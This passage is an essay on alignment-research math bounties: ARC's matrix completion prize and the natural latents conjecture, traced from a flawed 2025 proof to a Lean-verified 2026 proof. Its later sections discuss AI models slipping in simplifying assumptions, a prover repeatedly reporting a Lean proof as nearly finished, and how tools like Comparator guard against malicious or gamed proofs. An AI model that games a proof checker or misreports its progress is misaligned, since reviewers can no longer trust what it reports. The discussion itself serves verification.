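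Bagchi and Stavrianos received their award for helping ARC realise that it should give up. A proof of the same conclusion could have earned ten times as much. The announcement describes each award in a single line, so it is not clear how ARC arrived at equal sums. It also does not record the payments.

Christiano mainly concluded that the problems were hard and that ARC was probably not overlooking a simple solution. He guessed that a polynomial dependence on ε was possible and a logarithmic one was not, though even the polynomial result looked challenging. The offer drew no solution in almost five months, which is reasonable evidence against an easy answer but only weak evidence that no answer exists.

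### The property ARC gave up

The questions came from ARC's search for a heuristic estimator. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes this as a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity from incomplete arguments. The estimator treats quantities as independent until an argument shows a connection.

One test case was vᵀAAᵀv, which is never negative because it is the squared length of Aᵀv. Suppose an argument contains only m computed entries of AAᵀ. Because ARC wanted estimates to add up consistently, the estimator must in effect choose a completed matrix B and report vᵀBv. In the 3-by-3 example, filling the gap with zero would give a squared length of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6 when v = (1, −1, 1). The estimates are nonnegative for every v only if B is PSD, and finding such a B quickly is the problem posed in Question 2.

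In early 2023, ARC hoped for an estimator that was never negative in this sense. After the contest, it expected this to be too hard to compute. A theorem by Eric Neyman supports this expectation. Unless the complexity classes P and PP are equal, no fast estimator can meet ARC's other requirements and also give a non-negative estimate of f(x) whenever it has a proof that f(x) is non-negative for all x. PP includes problems such as deciding whether a formula is true for more than half of its possible inputs, and few researchers expect these problems to have fast solutions.

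ARC therefore required only that the estimate for a particular v be non-negative when someone asks about that v and supplies a proof that the answer is non-negative. B no longer has to be PSD, and it can change with each new v. In the example, a proof about (1, −1, 1) might lead the estimator to raise the missing entry from 0 to 0.3, which raises the estimate from −0.6 to 0. The vector (1, −2, 1) would still give −0.6 until someone asked about it and supplied a proof.

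This was a sensible way to use a failed bounty. ARC had asked for a property because it seemed natural, and when the property seemed to require too much computation, ARC checked whether a weaker one would be enough. The evidence from the prize was only suggestive, and Neyman's theorem, which did not come from the contest, gave the more rigorous reason. Later work examined other requirements. Neyman studied linearity and respect for proofs in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

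### Angell's solutions after the close

Rico Angell's *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (2024) appeared on 8 January, 19 days after the results. Angell, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, cited the results post and did not claim to solve the logarithmic version. The paper restates both questions as semidefinite programs, optimisation problems whose unknown is a PSD matrix, and applies an existing iterative algorithm called a spectral bundle method.

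For Question 1, the algorithm looks for a certificate that no completion exists. It gives each known position a weight so that the matrix of weights, with zeros everywhere else, is PSD. If a completion exists, the sum of the known entries, each multiplied by its weight, cannot be negative. In the four-arrow example, the weights can be 1.5 on the diagonal, −1 on each 0.9 and 1 on each −0.9. The diagonal contributes 6 and the eight other known entries contribute −7.2, so the sum is −1.2 and no completion exists.

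Angell calculates that about 1/ε steps are enough, which gives the running time in the table. The certificates are sound, but the argument for the step count has a gap. Doubling every weight doubles the total, so a total of −1.2 can become −2.4, then −4.8, without limit. The lowest possible total is therefore either zero or unbounded, but Angell's proof assumes that it is finite and tests whether it is below −ε. A better measure would be how far the known entries are from those of any PSD matrix. Angell uses this for Question 2, where the step count rises to 1/ε², and the same would presumably happen for Question 1. The step count also treats the steepness of the function being minimised as a constant, but the steepness can grow in proportion to n, and the number of steps depends on its square.

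| | Running time, ignoring logarithms of n | What ε limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original Question 1 | nm, logarithmic in 1/ε | How far eigenvalues may fall below zero |
| Weaker Question 1 | nm/ε | Ratio of lowest to highest eigenvalue |
| Angell, Question 1 | The smaller of nm/ε and m/ε^1.5 | The weighted total |
| Original Question 2 | nm, logarithmic in 1/ε | How far eigenvalues may fall below zero |
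| Angell, Question 2 | n√m/ε² plus the smaller of nm/ε² and m/ε^2.5 | Mismatch with the given entries |

The running time for Question 2 depends on storing a compressed version of the solution. Without compression, n√m/ε² becomes n²/ε². The algorithm's output is always PSD but matches the given entries only approximately. ARC had asked for the entries to agree and allowed slightly negative eigenvalues. Simply replacing the approximate entries with the exact ones fixes this mismatch, and it lowers the eigenvalues by at most ε, which ARC would have accepted.

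Neither result answers the original questions, because the running time depends polynomially on ε. The stated time for Question 1 would fit the weaker version, but Angell would have had to close the gap in the proof and express ε as a ratio of eigenvalues. If the paper had arrived in September, ARC could reasonably have asked for more detail and made a partial award. Angell also wrote that the results "somewhat support" the view that a logarithmic dependence would require much more time, but a slow algorithm is little evidence that a faster one is impossible.

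ARC does not seem to have responded publicly. Neither of its posts about the prize mentions the paper, and there is no record of a ruling or payment. ARC was not obliged to give Angell a ruling because the prize had closed, and it had already stopped looking for the property that a fast algorithm would have provided. It has since reorganised its research around another idea, the Matching Sampling Principle.

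## The 2025 natural latents bounty: a solution by its own authors that failed

On 21 April 2025, alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture in information theory. They closed the bounty in August because they thought they had solved the problem themselves. About eight weeks later, two outsiders showed that a step in their solution was false. ARC, by contrast, had weakened its matrix question after outsiders persuaded it that the original was too hard.

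### Two kinds of natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell study how different minds could arrive at the same concepts. Their candidate for a shared concept is a natural latent, a hidden variable that explains what two observed variables have in common and that an observer can learn about from either one. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) uses the example of a biased die rolled in two batches of 1,000. The bias is a natural latent because an observer can estimate it about equally well from either batch and, once they know it, learns nothing about one batch from the other.

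Call the two batches X₁ and X₂ and the latent Λ. A natural latent has to meet three conditions, each with an error of at most ε, and the stochastic and deterministic kinds differ in two of them:

| Condition | Stochastic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X₁; X₂ ∣ Λ) ≤ ε | I(X₁; X₂ ∣ Λ) ≤ ε |
| Redundancy, given X₁ | I(Λ; X₂ ∣ X₁) ≤ ε | H(Λ ∣ X₁) ≤ ε |
| Redundancy, given X₂ | I(Λ; X₁ ∣ X₂) ≤ ε | H(Λ ∣ X₂) ≤ ε |

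Mediation means that the latent Λ accounts for nearly all the dependence between the batches. For a stochastic latent, redundancy means that someone who has seen one batch learns little more about Λ from the other. For a deterministic latent, it means that seeing one batch is enough to be almost certain of Λ.

The exact bias of the die fails the deterministic test. After 1,000 rolls an observer may know that a six comes up about 30% of the time, but not whether the true figure is 29.6% or 30.3%. A second batch removes only a little of that uncertainty. A stochastic latent can also contain pure noise. If someone writes a random number next to the bias, the pair is still a stochastic natural latent, because neither batch carries any information about the number. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with the same ε, since the other batch cannot remove more uncertainty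 than one batch leaves.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the reverse is roughly true, meaning that if a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error not much larger. The deterministic latent need not be the same variable as the stochastic one. For the die, it might be a coarser description of the bias.

They already knew that this holds when ε is zero. The possible pairs of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, with each value of either variable in only one block. Within each block, the two variables are independent. The block can therefore be determined from either variable, and its label is a deterministic natural latent. When errors are allowed, the blocks can lack clear boundaries. For example, the bias of a die varies smoothly, so there is no obvious place to divide it into blocks.

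The two coins from the first section show what the conjecture requires. The identity of the coin has a stochastic error of 0.211 bits. As a deterministic latent it has an error of 0.469 bits, but the blank label has an error of only 0.320 bits, or about 1.5ε. So the conjecture holds comfortably in that case, but a proof has to cover every pair of variables.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because deterministic latents are easier to work with. A realistic model of the world may contain noisy latents, so without the result, using only deterministic latents would mean giving up generality.

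### The terms and the first attempts

The bounty offered the full $500 for a proof with an error of "roughly ε". An error of "2ε or 3ε would be fine", but whether a much larger bound qualified "may be a judgement call on our part". A counterexample might earn "some fraction of the bounty", depending on how much hope it left.

Several people tried to build a deterministic latent by discarding detail. One imagined 32 coins, with chances of heads spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and suggested keeping only a label for whether the chosen coin favours heads. Two batches of 200 tosses would nearly always give the same label. But one of the posters pointed out that the label fails the mediation condition, because coins with a 60% and a 90% chance of heads get the same label, so the first batch still helps a lot in predicting the second. Keeping more detail improves mediation but makes the label harder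 to recover, and a proof would have to show that a good compromise always exists. The poster considered this one of the best ways to attack the problem.

The same thread contains advice that the posters later withdrew. A commenter was trying to compute the deterministic latent directly from the observed variables, and a poster replied that this probably wouldn't work because it would make the KL divergences blow up. After two people questioned the reasoning, the poster eventually agreed that it was wrong and that functions of the observed variables were probably the right approach. Until then, a solver who trusted the poster, who was also a judge, would have had good reason to abandon the approach. The posters' own proof in August ended with a latent that was a function of the observed variables.

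### Example distributions that missed by more than 5ε

Another commenter looked for a counterexample, paraphrased here. Someone tosses a fair coin and two people report the result. Each is wrong 10% of the time. 44% of the time, the second person is right if the first is right and wrong if the first is wrong. Otherwise, their mistakes are independent. The toss is a stochastic natural latent of the two reports, with an ε of 0.091 bits. The table gives the errors of four possible deterministic latents, in bits.

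| Label | Mediation error | Uncertainty given report 1 | Uncertainty given report 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toss | 0.089 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1.027 |
| Blank | 0.528 | 0 | 0 | 0.528 |
| Copy of report 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| Whether both reports are heads | 0.007 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.479 |

The bounty limits each error separately, so only the largest error in each row matters. The toss, the blank label and the copy each have at least one error above 5ε (0.457 bits).

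The commenter began with those three labels and relied on two AI models for the arithmetic. The comment also wrongly stated that the toss makes the reports independent, a mistake that a reader spotted. The commenter then checked seven labels with hand-written code and found that all of them missed by more than 5ε. The label in the last row comes from a reply in the thread. It brings the error down to about 2.5ε, but according to the same reply, a computer search easily found other distributions where it too missed by more than 5ε.

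None of this amounted to a counterexample, because nobody had ruled out every other label. If someone had, the result would have refuted a bound of 2ε or 3ε, the only ones Wentworth and Lorell had promised to accept, but not a bound of 6ε or 9ε. To refute every constant, a solver needs a family of examples in which the ratio grows without limit. A single example at 5ε would have left a good deal of hope for a similar conjecture, so it might have earned a small fraction of the $500 or nothing, though the thread contains no ruling on it.

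### The posters' own proof

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that a deterministic latent always exists with errors of at most 9ε. They had spent most of the previous four months on the problem and expected the result to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. The post officially closed the bounty. On the bounty post, they joked that they had solved the problem and would accept a $500 bonus.

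A bound of 9ε is three times the largest bound the posters had called fine, so an outsider who submitted it would have needed one of the judgement calls that the posters had reserved for themselves. The posters made that call in their own favour and closed the bounty on the day the proof appeared, before outside readers could check it. No money was at stake, and the numerical evidence suggested that the bound could be improved, but anyone still working on a better one lost the chance to win the prize.

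The proof starts by replacing the latent with a resampled version. In the die example, someone looks only at the second batch, works out how likely each bias is given those rolls, and draws a bias at random with those probabilities. Given the second batch, the first then provides no further information about the drawn value, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. For the other redundancy error, Wentworth and Lorell used a lemma (an intermediate theorem) from their earlier post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), according to which resampling leaves that error at no more than 9ε. They then applied the lemma again with the latent and one of the observed variables swapped, and got the same limit for the mediation error.

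They then considered the best latents obtainable from this starting point, meaning those in which no error can fall without another rising. If one redundancy error is zero in such a latent, any two of its values that can occur with the same X₂ are interchangeable, and merging them increases none of the errors. Once all such values are merged, X₂ determines the latent's value. The result is a deterministic latent with one error of zero and two of at most 9ε. Wentworth and Lorell called this "a big and very welcome surprise".

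### The invalid Taylor expansion

The lemma's proof first shrinks the errors by replacing the latent with one that shows the original's value with some small probability and is otherwise blank. Every error shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change, and a bound proved for arbitrarily small errors would also hold for large ones. One reader commented that this step "feels like magic" and that they were "kinda suspicious of it", but they had no trouble with the rest.

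For small errors, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the KL divergence, measured with natural logarithms, with an approximation:

D(P ‖ Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

The sum is a squared Hellinger distance, which treats the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates. As with ordinary distance, the Hellinger distance between two distributions is at most the total length of any series of steps between them. The proof uses three steps to connect the two distributions it compares. Leaving aside the factor of 2, each step is at most √ε long, so the distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring this gives the 9ε bound.

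The approximation comes from a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a series in powers of a small quantity. Wentworth and Lorell dropped the cubic and higher terms, which is valid when q/p is close to 1. The shrinking step makes the difference between p and q tiny, but it scales both by the same factor, so q/p does not change.

For example, suppose an outcome has a probability of 10% under P and 0.1% under Q. The true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, and this remains the case if both probabilities are 1,000 times smaller. The mismatch grows without limit as the ratio of p to q increases.

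Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw in mid-October. They had planned to try for the bounty as a project with Dovetail, a research group, but the proof appeared just before they started, so they decided to work through it and improve the bound. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall finding the flaw after about 20 hours and spending several more days verifying it.

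The posters first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the full formula multiplies each outcome's contribution by its probability, so the cubic term goes to zero as the errors shrink. It does, but the squared terms go to zero at the same rate, so the cubic term never becomes negligible relative to them. After checking the code and the mathematics, the posters agreed that the approximation didn't hold.

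Besides the gap in the proof, Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample to the lemma itself. In it, resampling produces a redundancy error more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors, which is above the lemma's limit of 9 times. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the counterexample by fixing the ratio between two of its parameters and letting both approach zero. They found that raising a third parameter could then make the bound fail by as much as they liked. One of their settings used values of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. No constant multiple of ε would therefore work as a bound, including looser ones such as 20ε or 1,000ε.

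### Why both sides suspected their software

Wentworth and Lorell's own numerical searches had turned up similar cases, in which nearly all the probability was on one outcome, but they attributed them to numerical error. The evidence they published with the lemma looked reassuring because the worst case they accepted had an error of about 4 times the sum of the two original errors. That is at most 8 times the larger error, just inside the limit of 9.

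One of the finders was also "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day looking for it in the code. The suspicion was reasonable because ordinary software stores only about 16 significant digits. When one outcome has almost all the probability, the errors are small differences between nearly equal numbers, and rounding can change the result by more than the differences themselves. The pair switched to sympy, which can calculate to as many digits as the user chooses, but found that it sometimes lost precision without warning, so they moved to Mathematica.

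By then the pair had carefully worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. They kept investigating the strange results because they wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to improve the proof. The posters had seen similar numbers but had not checked them with more precise software. A counterexample is easy to check once somebody writes it down exactly, but it took days to decide that the strange output deserved that much attention.

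The finders and the posters also calculated the error ratio differently. The finders divided by the largest of the original errors, while the posters divided by their sum. For one of the finders' examples, which took the mediation error into account, the finders reported a ratio of more than 9.77, and the posters calculated about 3.4 from the same parameters. Both figures were correct, but the difference in method also affects how the later numerical results compare with the bounty's terms.

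### The lemma and the conjecture

The counterexample refuted the lemma but left the conjecture open. The lemma was that resampling any latent keeps the errors small. The conjecture is only that a good deterministic latent exists. Even where resampling fails badly, a deterministic latent found another way may still work well.

The posters at first put the chance of a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a large part of their theory above 80%, and considered giving up KL divergence as a measure of error. One of the finders was more optimistic. After about a week of looking for distributions without a good deterministic latent, they had found none, and the best deterministic error was always within a factor of 2 of the best stochastic one.

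The posters also tried to repair the lemma. They hoped that if they forced a distribution to satisfy two of the conditions in turn, its distance from the original would be at most a small multiple of the distances from imposing each condition separately. Lorell found numerically that this fails in general. With some help from a language model, the posters then proved it for the two redundancy conditions, where the combined distance is at most the sum of the separate ones. The result is correct, but it bounds the distance from the original distribution, while the lemma concerns the errors of the resampled one, so it didn't restore the proof.

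### The change to Jensen-Shannon divergence

On 31 October, Lorell published a version of the lemma that does hold, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). It measures every error with a different quantity:

JS(P ‖ Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of P and Q. One commenter gave a plausible explanation of why using Jensen-Shannon divergence helps. KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under P. The lemma assumes that the errors are small when weighted by the original probabilities, but its conclusion weights them by the resampled ones. If resampling makes a rare outcome much more common, an error that hardly counted before can dominate. Jensen-Shannon divergence uses weights from both distributions, so it takes such an outcome into account from the start.

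Its square root also behaves like a true distance, so the geometric argument holds without approximation. Resampling from X₁ reduces one redundancy error to zero. If all the original errors are at most ε, the other two are at most (2√ε + √ε)², which is 9ε again. Lorell tested the bounds numerically on three binary variables and found no violations. The original lemma had also passed its authors' tests, so these results add little evidence, but the new proof doesn't depend on the step that failed.

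Replacing KL divergence with Jensen-Shannon divergence changes the problem substantially. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand under P and zero under Q. The KL divergence is infinite, because Q rules out an outcome that P allows, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.0005 bits. A latent can therefore have tiny errors by the new measure and enormous ones by the measure in the bounty. Another commenter defended KL divergence because it measures how much worse predictions of the world are when made with the wrong model, which is what should matter in a theory of shared concepts.

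Lorell wrote that he and Wentworth weren't sure whether they should switch measures. The new lemma replaced only the first half of the August proof, and the second half still used the old measure. Wentworth and Lorell do not appear to have revised the bounty's terms, so a solver who proved the whole conjecture for Jensen-Shannon divergence could not have known whether the proof would count.

### The search that reached 1.82

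Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original conjecture part-time. In January 2026, they reported that they had neither proved it nor found a counterexample, but that they thought it was true.

They started with deterministic latents that are always available. A blank label has a total error equal to the mutual information between the two observed variables, so it works well when they are nearly independent. A copy of one variable has a total error equal to that variable's conditional entropy given the other, so it works well when each nearly determines the other, and the difficult cases fall between these two extremes.

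They concentrated on two binary variables that each take either value half the time, so only how often the two agree can vary. For each rate of agreement, they searched by computer for the stochastic and the deterministic latent with the smallest total error. The deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. They came close to a proof for this family. They found a formula for the best stochastic latent and showed that no small change improves it, but they did not rule out that a completely different latent could do better.

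Searches over other pairs of binary variables found nothing worse. For variables with three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that were failures of the search. The pair considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. That seems fair for variables with few values, but the search became much less reliable as the number of values grew. The lemma had also failed on extreme distributions, which this kind of search can easily miss.

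The figure of 1.82 compares total errors, while the bounty limits each error separately, so it does not guarantee errors within the 2ε that Wentworth and Lorell had said would be fine. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε. A ratio of 1.82 then limits the deterministic total to about 5.5ε, and any one error could in principle be nearly that large. In the example of two reports of a coin toss, the toss has a total stochastic error of 0.271 bits and the copy of one report has a total deterministic error of 0.472 bits, a ratio of about 1.7. Measured separately, as the bounty requires, the same copy has an error of more than 5ε. Proving the 1.82 for all variables would have been a major advance on the problem, but Wentworth and Lorell would still have had to decide whether it was close enough to "roughly ε".

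Harwood and Gillen also suggested that the conjecture could be proved by showing that the stochastic error is always at least a fixed fraction of the error of the best blank or copied label. A commenter ruled this out with two random bit strings whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, while the blank and copied labels both have errors as large as the number of shared bits. The counterexample is three sentences long and needs no software, and Harwood and Gillen accepted it at once.

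### No recorded payment or reopening

There is no record that Gillen and Harwood received any of the $500. They don't mention a payment from Wentworth and Lorell in their account. They do acknowledge that ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funded Harwood's part of the work, but that was research funding unconnected with the bounty.

The two outsiders who found the counterexample had little claim to the bounty under its literal terms. The posters had offered a fraction of the money for a counterexample to the conjecture, but this was a counterexample to a lemma in a proof written after the terms. The bounty had also closed by the time they found it. They had a much stronger case based on the purpose of the offer, because Wentworth and Lorell had been about to build most of their research on a false result and the counterexample stopped them. ARC had paid $500 for an analysis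 that helped it realise it should give up on a question, and this was at least as useful. The natural latents terms had no provision for that kind of help, so any payment would have been a gift.

It is also unclear whether the bounty reopened. The notice on the bounty post still says that the bounty is closed, followed by the joke about the bonus and then "Nope, nevermind." That last phrase clearly withdraws the claim to have solved the problem, but it doesn't settle whether the $500 became available again. In the correction at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the authors write that they couldn't repair the broken step, but they don't mention the money. Gillen and Harwood kept calling the problem "the bounty conjecture", but anyone who solved it in early 2026 would have had to ask whether there was still a bounty. In August 2026 Lorell published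 a machine-checked proof, with a constant of 1,771.

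## The 2026 machine-checked proof: whether a constant of 1,771 answers the question

On 11 August 2026, almost a year after the failed proof, Lorell announced a new one. Lorell had spent about a month testing ways to use language models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof against a formal statement. The new proof, which passed that check, shows that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, but its total error may be up to 1,771 times larger.

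### What Lorell proved

The theorem compares the sum of the three deterministic errors with the sum of the three stochastic ones:

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

Here X₁ and X₂ are any two variables with finitely many values, Λ is any latent, and Γ is a deterministic function of X₁ and X₂. The same constant, C = 1,771, works for every pair of variables, however many values they have.

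Lorell described this form as stronger than the original goal. The bounty measured a latent by its largest error, so a latent with one error of 0.01 bits and two of zero counted the same as a latent with three errors of 0.01 bits. Lorell's theorem gives the first latent a limit one third as large as the second's.

The large constant still limits what the theorem adds. In the earlier example of two people reporting a coin toss, the toss has a total stochastic error of 0.271 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 480 bits, but a blank label has a total error of only 0.528 bits. For two variables that share one bit, a blank label has a total error of one bit, so the theorem adds nothing unless the total stochastic error is below about 0.0006 bits.

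Lorell expected the true constant to be far smaller, because numerical tests kept producing a ratio of about 1.838. Harwood and Gillen had found almost the same figure for binary variables in January.

### From 1,771 to below 7

Readers soon lowered the constant. One used Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, to get it down to 698, and further versions lowered it to 517 and then 96. Alexis Olson then rewrote the argument as a single proof, using Lorell's work and the later improvements, and brought the constant below 7. Lean has checked that version too.

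Other readers worked on a lower bound. To show that C must be more than 1.9, for example, someone must find a pair of variables and a stochastic latent such that every deterministic latent has more than 1.9 times the stochastic latent's total error. Readers raised the bound to 1.938, 1.948 and 1.96, and one wondered whether the true constant was exactly 2. A later example, built on a circle of 30 points, shows that the constant for all variables is above 2, though a separate Lean proof gives a constant of 2 for two binary variables.

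The proof for the circle uses interval arithmetic and exact fractions instead of Lean. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number, which avoids the doubts about rounding that had delayed the discovery of the 2025 flaw. The circle example shows that the earlier numerical evidence, which came mostly from variables with two or three values, was misleading. A circle is presumably hard for a deterministic latent because there is no natural place to divide it into blocks.

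The best constant is therefore between 2 and 7. One commenter also shared a prediction market on how low the proved constant would be by the end of September, with two extra weeks for checking proofs.

### What the bounty would have required

The bounty limited each error separately, but the theorem is about sums of errors. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the deterministic errors add up to at most 3Cε. Nearly all of that total could come from one error, so the theorem guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 3Cε.

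| Constant C | Limit on each deterministic error | Stochastic total at which the theorem starts to beat a blank label, for variables that share one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | 5,313ε | 0.0006 bits |
| 698 | 2,094ε | 0.0014 bits |
| 517 | 1,551ε | 0.0019 bits |
| 96 | 288ε | 0.010 bits |
| 7 | 21ε | 0.14 bits |

The original theorem's limit is 1,771 times the 3ε that Wentworth and Lorell had said would be fine.

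There is a good case that the theorem settles the conjecture anyway. The posters asked whether a stochastic latent implies a deterministic one "to within a comparable approximation", and the main uncertainty was whether any fixed multiple would be enough. The 2025 lemma failed because its ratio could grow without limit, and Lorell's theorem rules out the same problem for the conjecture. The theorem also meets the bounty's other mathematical requirements, since its bound shrinks to zero with ε and holds for both large and small ε. A Lean proof is also far more rigorous than the terms required.

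The case against is that 5,313ε is not "roughly ε" in any ordinary sense. Mathematicians would usually consider a bound of √ε weaker, but at ε = 0.0001 bits, √ε is 0.01 bits while 5,313ε is 0.53 bits. The theorem gives the smaller bound only when ε is below about 0.00000004 bits. Olson's constant gives a bound of 21ε, which is smaller than √ε for any ε below about 0.002 bits, so the improvement matters a great deal to anyone who wants to apply the result.

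A smaller C cannot bring the limit down to 3ε, because C is above 2 and the limit obtained in this way is therefore always above 6ε. Reaching 3ε would require proving a bound on the largest error directly, and that bound might not hold. The circle example doesn't show whether it does, because it compares totals.

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty because they thought they had proved a 9ε bound. Olson's 21ε is a little more than twice that, and a judge who had accepted 9ε would have found it hard to reject. The original 5,313ε is about 590 times larger than 9ε, so an outsider who had submitted it would have needed a much more generous ruling.

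No ruling appeared, and there is no public record of a payment to anyone. Lorell's announcement doesn't mention the $500. Lorell was offering the prize and so could hardly have collected it, but the people who lowered the constant had a better claim than Lorell acknowledged in the announcement. They turned a bound that was useful only for tiny errors into one close to what the bounty required. They also built on a proof by one of the judges, and the terms didn't say how to divide the money in that case. By then it had been unclear for months whether the bounty was still open.

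### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A Lean proof settled a question that at least one other attempt had failed to settle. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the same result. The model produced a claimed proof of a similar theorem with a large constant, but only after dozens of rounds of finding and repairing flaws, and the researcher could not tell how much of the argument was correct. The researcher asked for a Lean version, heard for a week that it needed only a couple more sessions, and gave up. Without a finished Lean proof, someone would have had to read the argument to check it.

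A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a finished Lean proof follows from the ones before. It cannot check whether the theorem's statement means what its author intended, so a person has to read that statement and every definition it depends on, such as those of entropy and conditional mutual information.

Lorell's theorem begins with a single constant and then covers all pairs of variables. If the order were reversed, so that each pair could have its own constant, the theorem would be almost trivial to prove. If a pair has a stochastic latent with no error, then it also has a deterministic one, as the posters had long known. Otherwise, the smallest stochastic total is above zero, and dividing the blank label's error by that total gives a constant that works for the pair. Both versions contain the words "there is a constant", and Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

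Extra assumptions cause similar trouble. For example, a model might produce a valid proof that assumes both variables are binary, which would cover only a small part of the conjecture. One commenter on Lorell's announcement had seen AI models add assumptions that made the task easier, and another warned that a model can easily prove something other than what its user wanted.

The commenter who had seen this also did the most useful check. Before the announcement, the commenter had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI. Lorell's files, with a small amount of connecting code, also proved that version. If Lorell's statement had missed a case or added an assumption, the connecting code would probably have failed. Two people could still misunderstand the conjecture in the same way, but that is much less likely when they have formalized it separately.

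The commenter then ran the result through Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A Lean file can run code while Lean processes it and can change what Lean's commands mean, so a malicious file could make a false theorem look proved. To avoid this, Comparator takes a "challenge" file, which contains only the statement and comes from someone the judge trusts, and a separate "solution" file, which contains the proof. It processes the solution in a sealed-off environment, exports the proof as plain data, and has the kernel check that data outside the environment. It also confirms that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge. A solver could still assume the conclusion as an axiom, but according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run also means that the proof uses only axioms the judge has permitted.

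The Lean reference manual calls Comparator the "gold standard" but describes it as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. A $500 bounty would not normally qualify. With AI-written proofs, though, the risk depends less on the size of the prize than on the model's training, because a model that learned to get proofs accepted by any means could cheat even without a prize.

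Comparator still depends on the challenge file. In the Lean community's Zulip chat archive, one participant wanted software to reduce thousands of lines of AI-written Lean to a short statement that a person could check. Another replied that generating the challenge from an AI's own files was an easy mistake to make, because the check works only if the challenge can be trusted. The commenter's version avoided this problem because it was written by hand.

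Other readers asked AI models to review Lorell's proof, including whether the statement matched the conjecture. One joked that the proof could be wrong only if the models were conspiring. Someone replied that they wouldn't need to conspire, since a model that reads a cheating model's text might start to reason the same way. That is speculative, but it is a reason to give a model's review less weight than a statement that a person wrote independently.

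### A weak version and an outdated number

Two later mistakes show how a correct Lean proof can prove less than its description claims. One contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observed variables, with a bound that depends on that number. The contributor read the formal statements and definitions and was satisfied with them, but noticed after a question about how the proof measured error that it covered weak natural latents instead of the intended strong ones.

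An observer can learn a strong natural latent from any one of the variables, but may need all but one of them to learn a weak natural latent. If someone splits a password into three pieces so that any two reveal it but one alone reveals nothing, the password passes the weak test for redundancy and fails the strong one. With two variables the tests are identical, because leaving one out leaves one. The mistake could therefore appear only when someone extended the theorem to more than two variables, and the contributor could not have seen it coming from the original statement.

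The contributor later added Lean proofs for strong latents and for every case between strong and weak. The kernel had correctly accepted the earlier proof, but the person who knew what the theorem was for had read it and missed the difference, which a commenter's question revealed.

The other mistake involved the constant of 698. A reader posted a review by Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, which had rebuilt the code from a clean copy. It found no gaps in the proof and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. But 698 appeared only in a theorem about an intermediate quantity, and the main theorems, which other people would cite or build on, still gave 1,771.

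This error was harmless because the code did prove the smaller constant and the main theorem only stated a weaker result, but it would have mattered in a bounty with a cutoff. If the challenge had asked for a constant below 1,000, Comparator would have rejected the main theorem, while the solver could truthfully have said that the code contained the necessary result. The posters of such a bounty would need to state in advance exactly which theorem a solver has to prove, including the constant.

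### A correct proof that nobody has read

Lorell did not write the proof out in ordinary prose because it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". Lorell also had not gone through its internal steps very carefully, and described this as both a drawback and an attraction of using Lean. As a result, when the proof appeared, Lorell could vouch for the theorem but could not explain why it was true.

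In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell welcomed the "qualitative new insights" that came with their argument in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and readers could follow it closely enough to find its flaw. The 2026 proof is correct but gave its readers no such insight. One commenter asked why the problem had been so difficult, and suggested that either the field lacked a theory in which the proof would be short, or the conjecture was somehow unnatural. Lorell had no idea which, but hoped that a simpler proof would help.

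How much this matters depends on why the posters wanted the result. They wanted to work with deterministic latents without losing generality. A theorem helps with that even if nobody understands its proof, because researchers can still cite it. The large constant made this difficult at first, because a realistic latent was unlikely to have errors small enough for the theorem to give an informative bound. Olson's version removes much of that difficulty.

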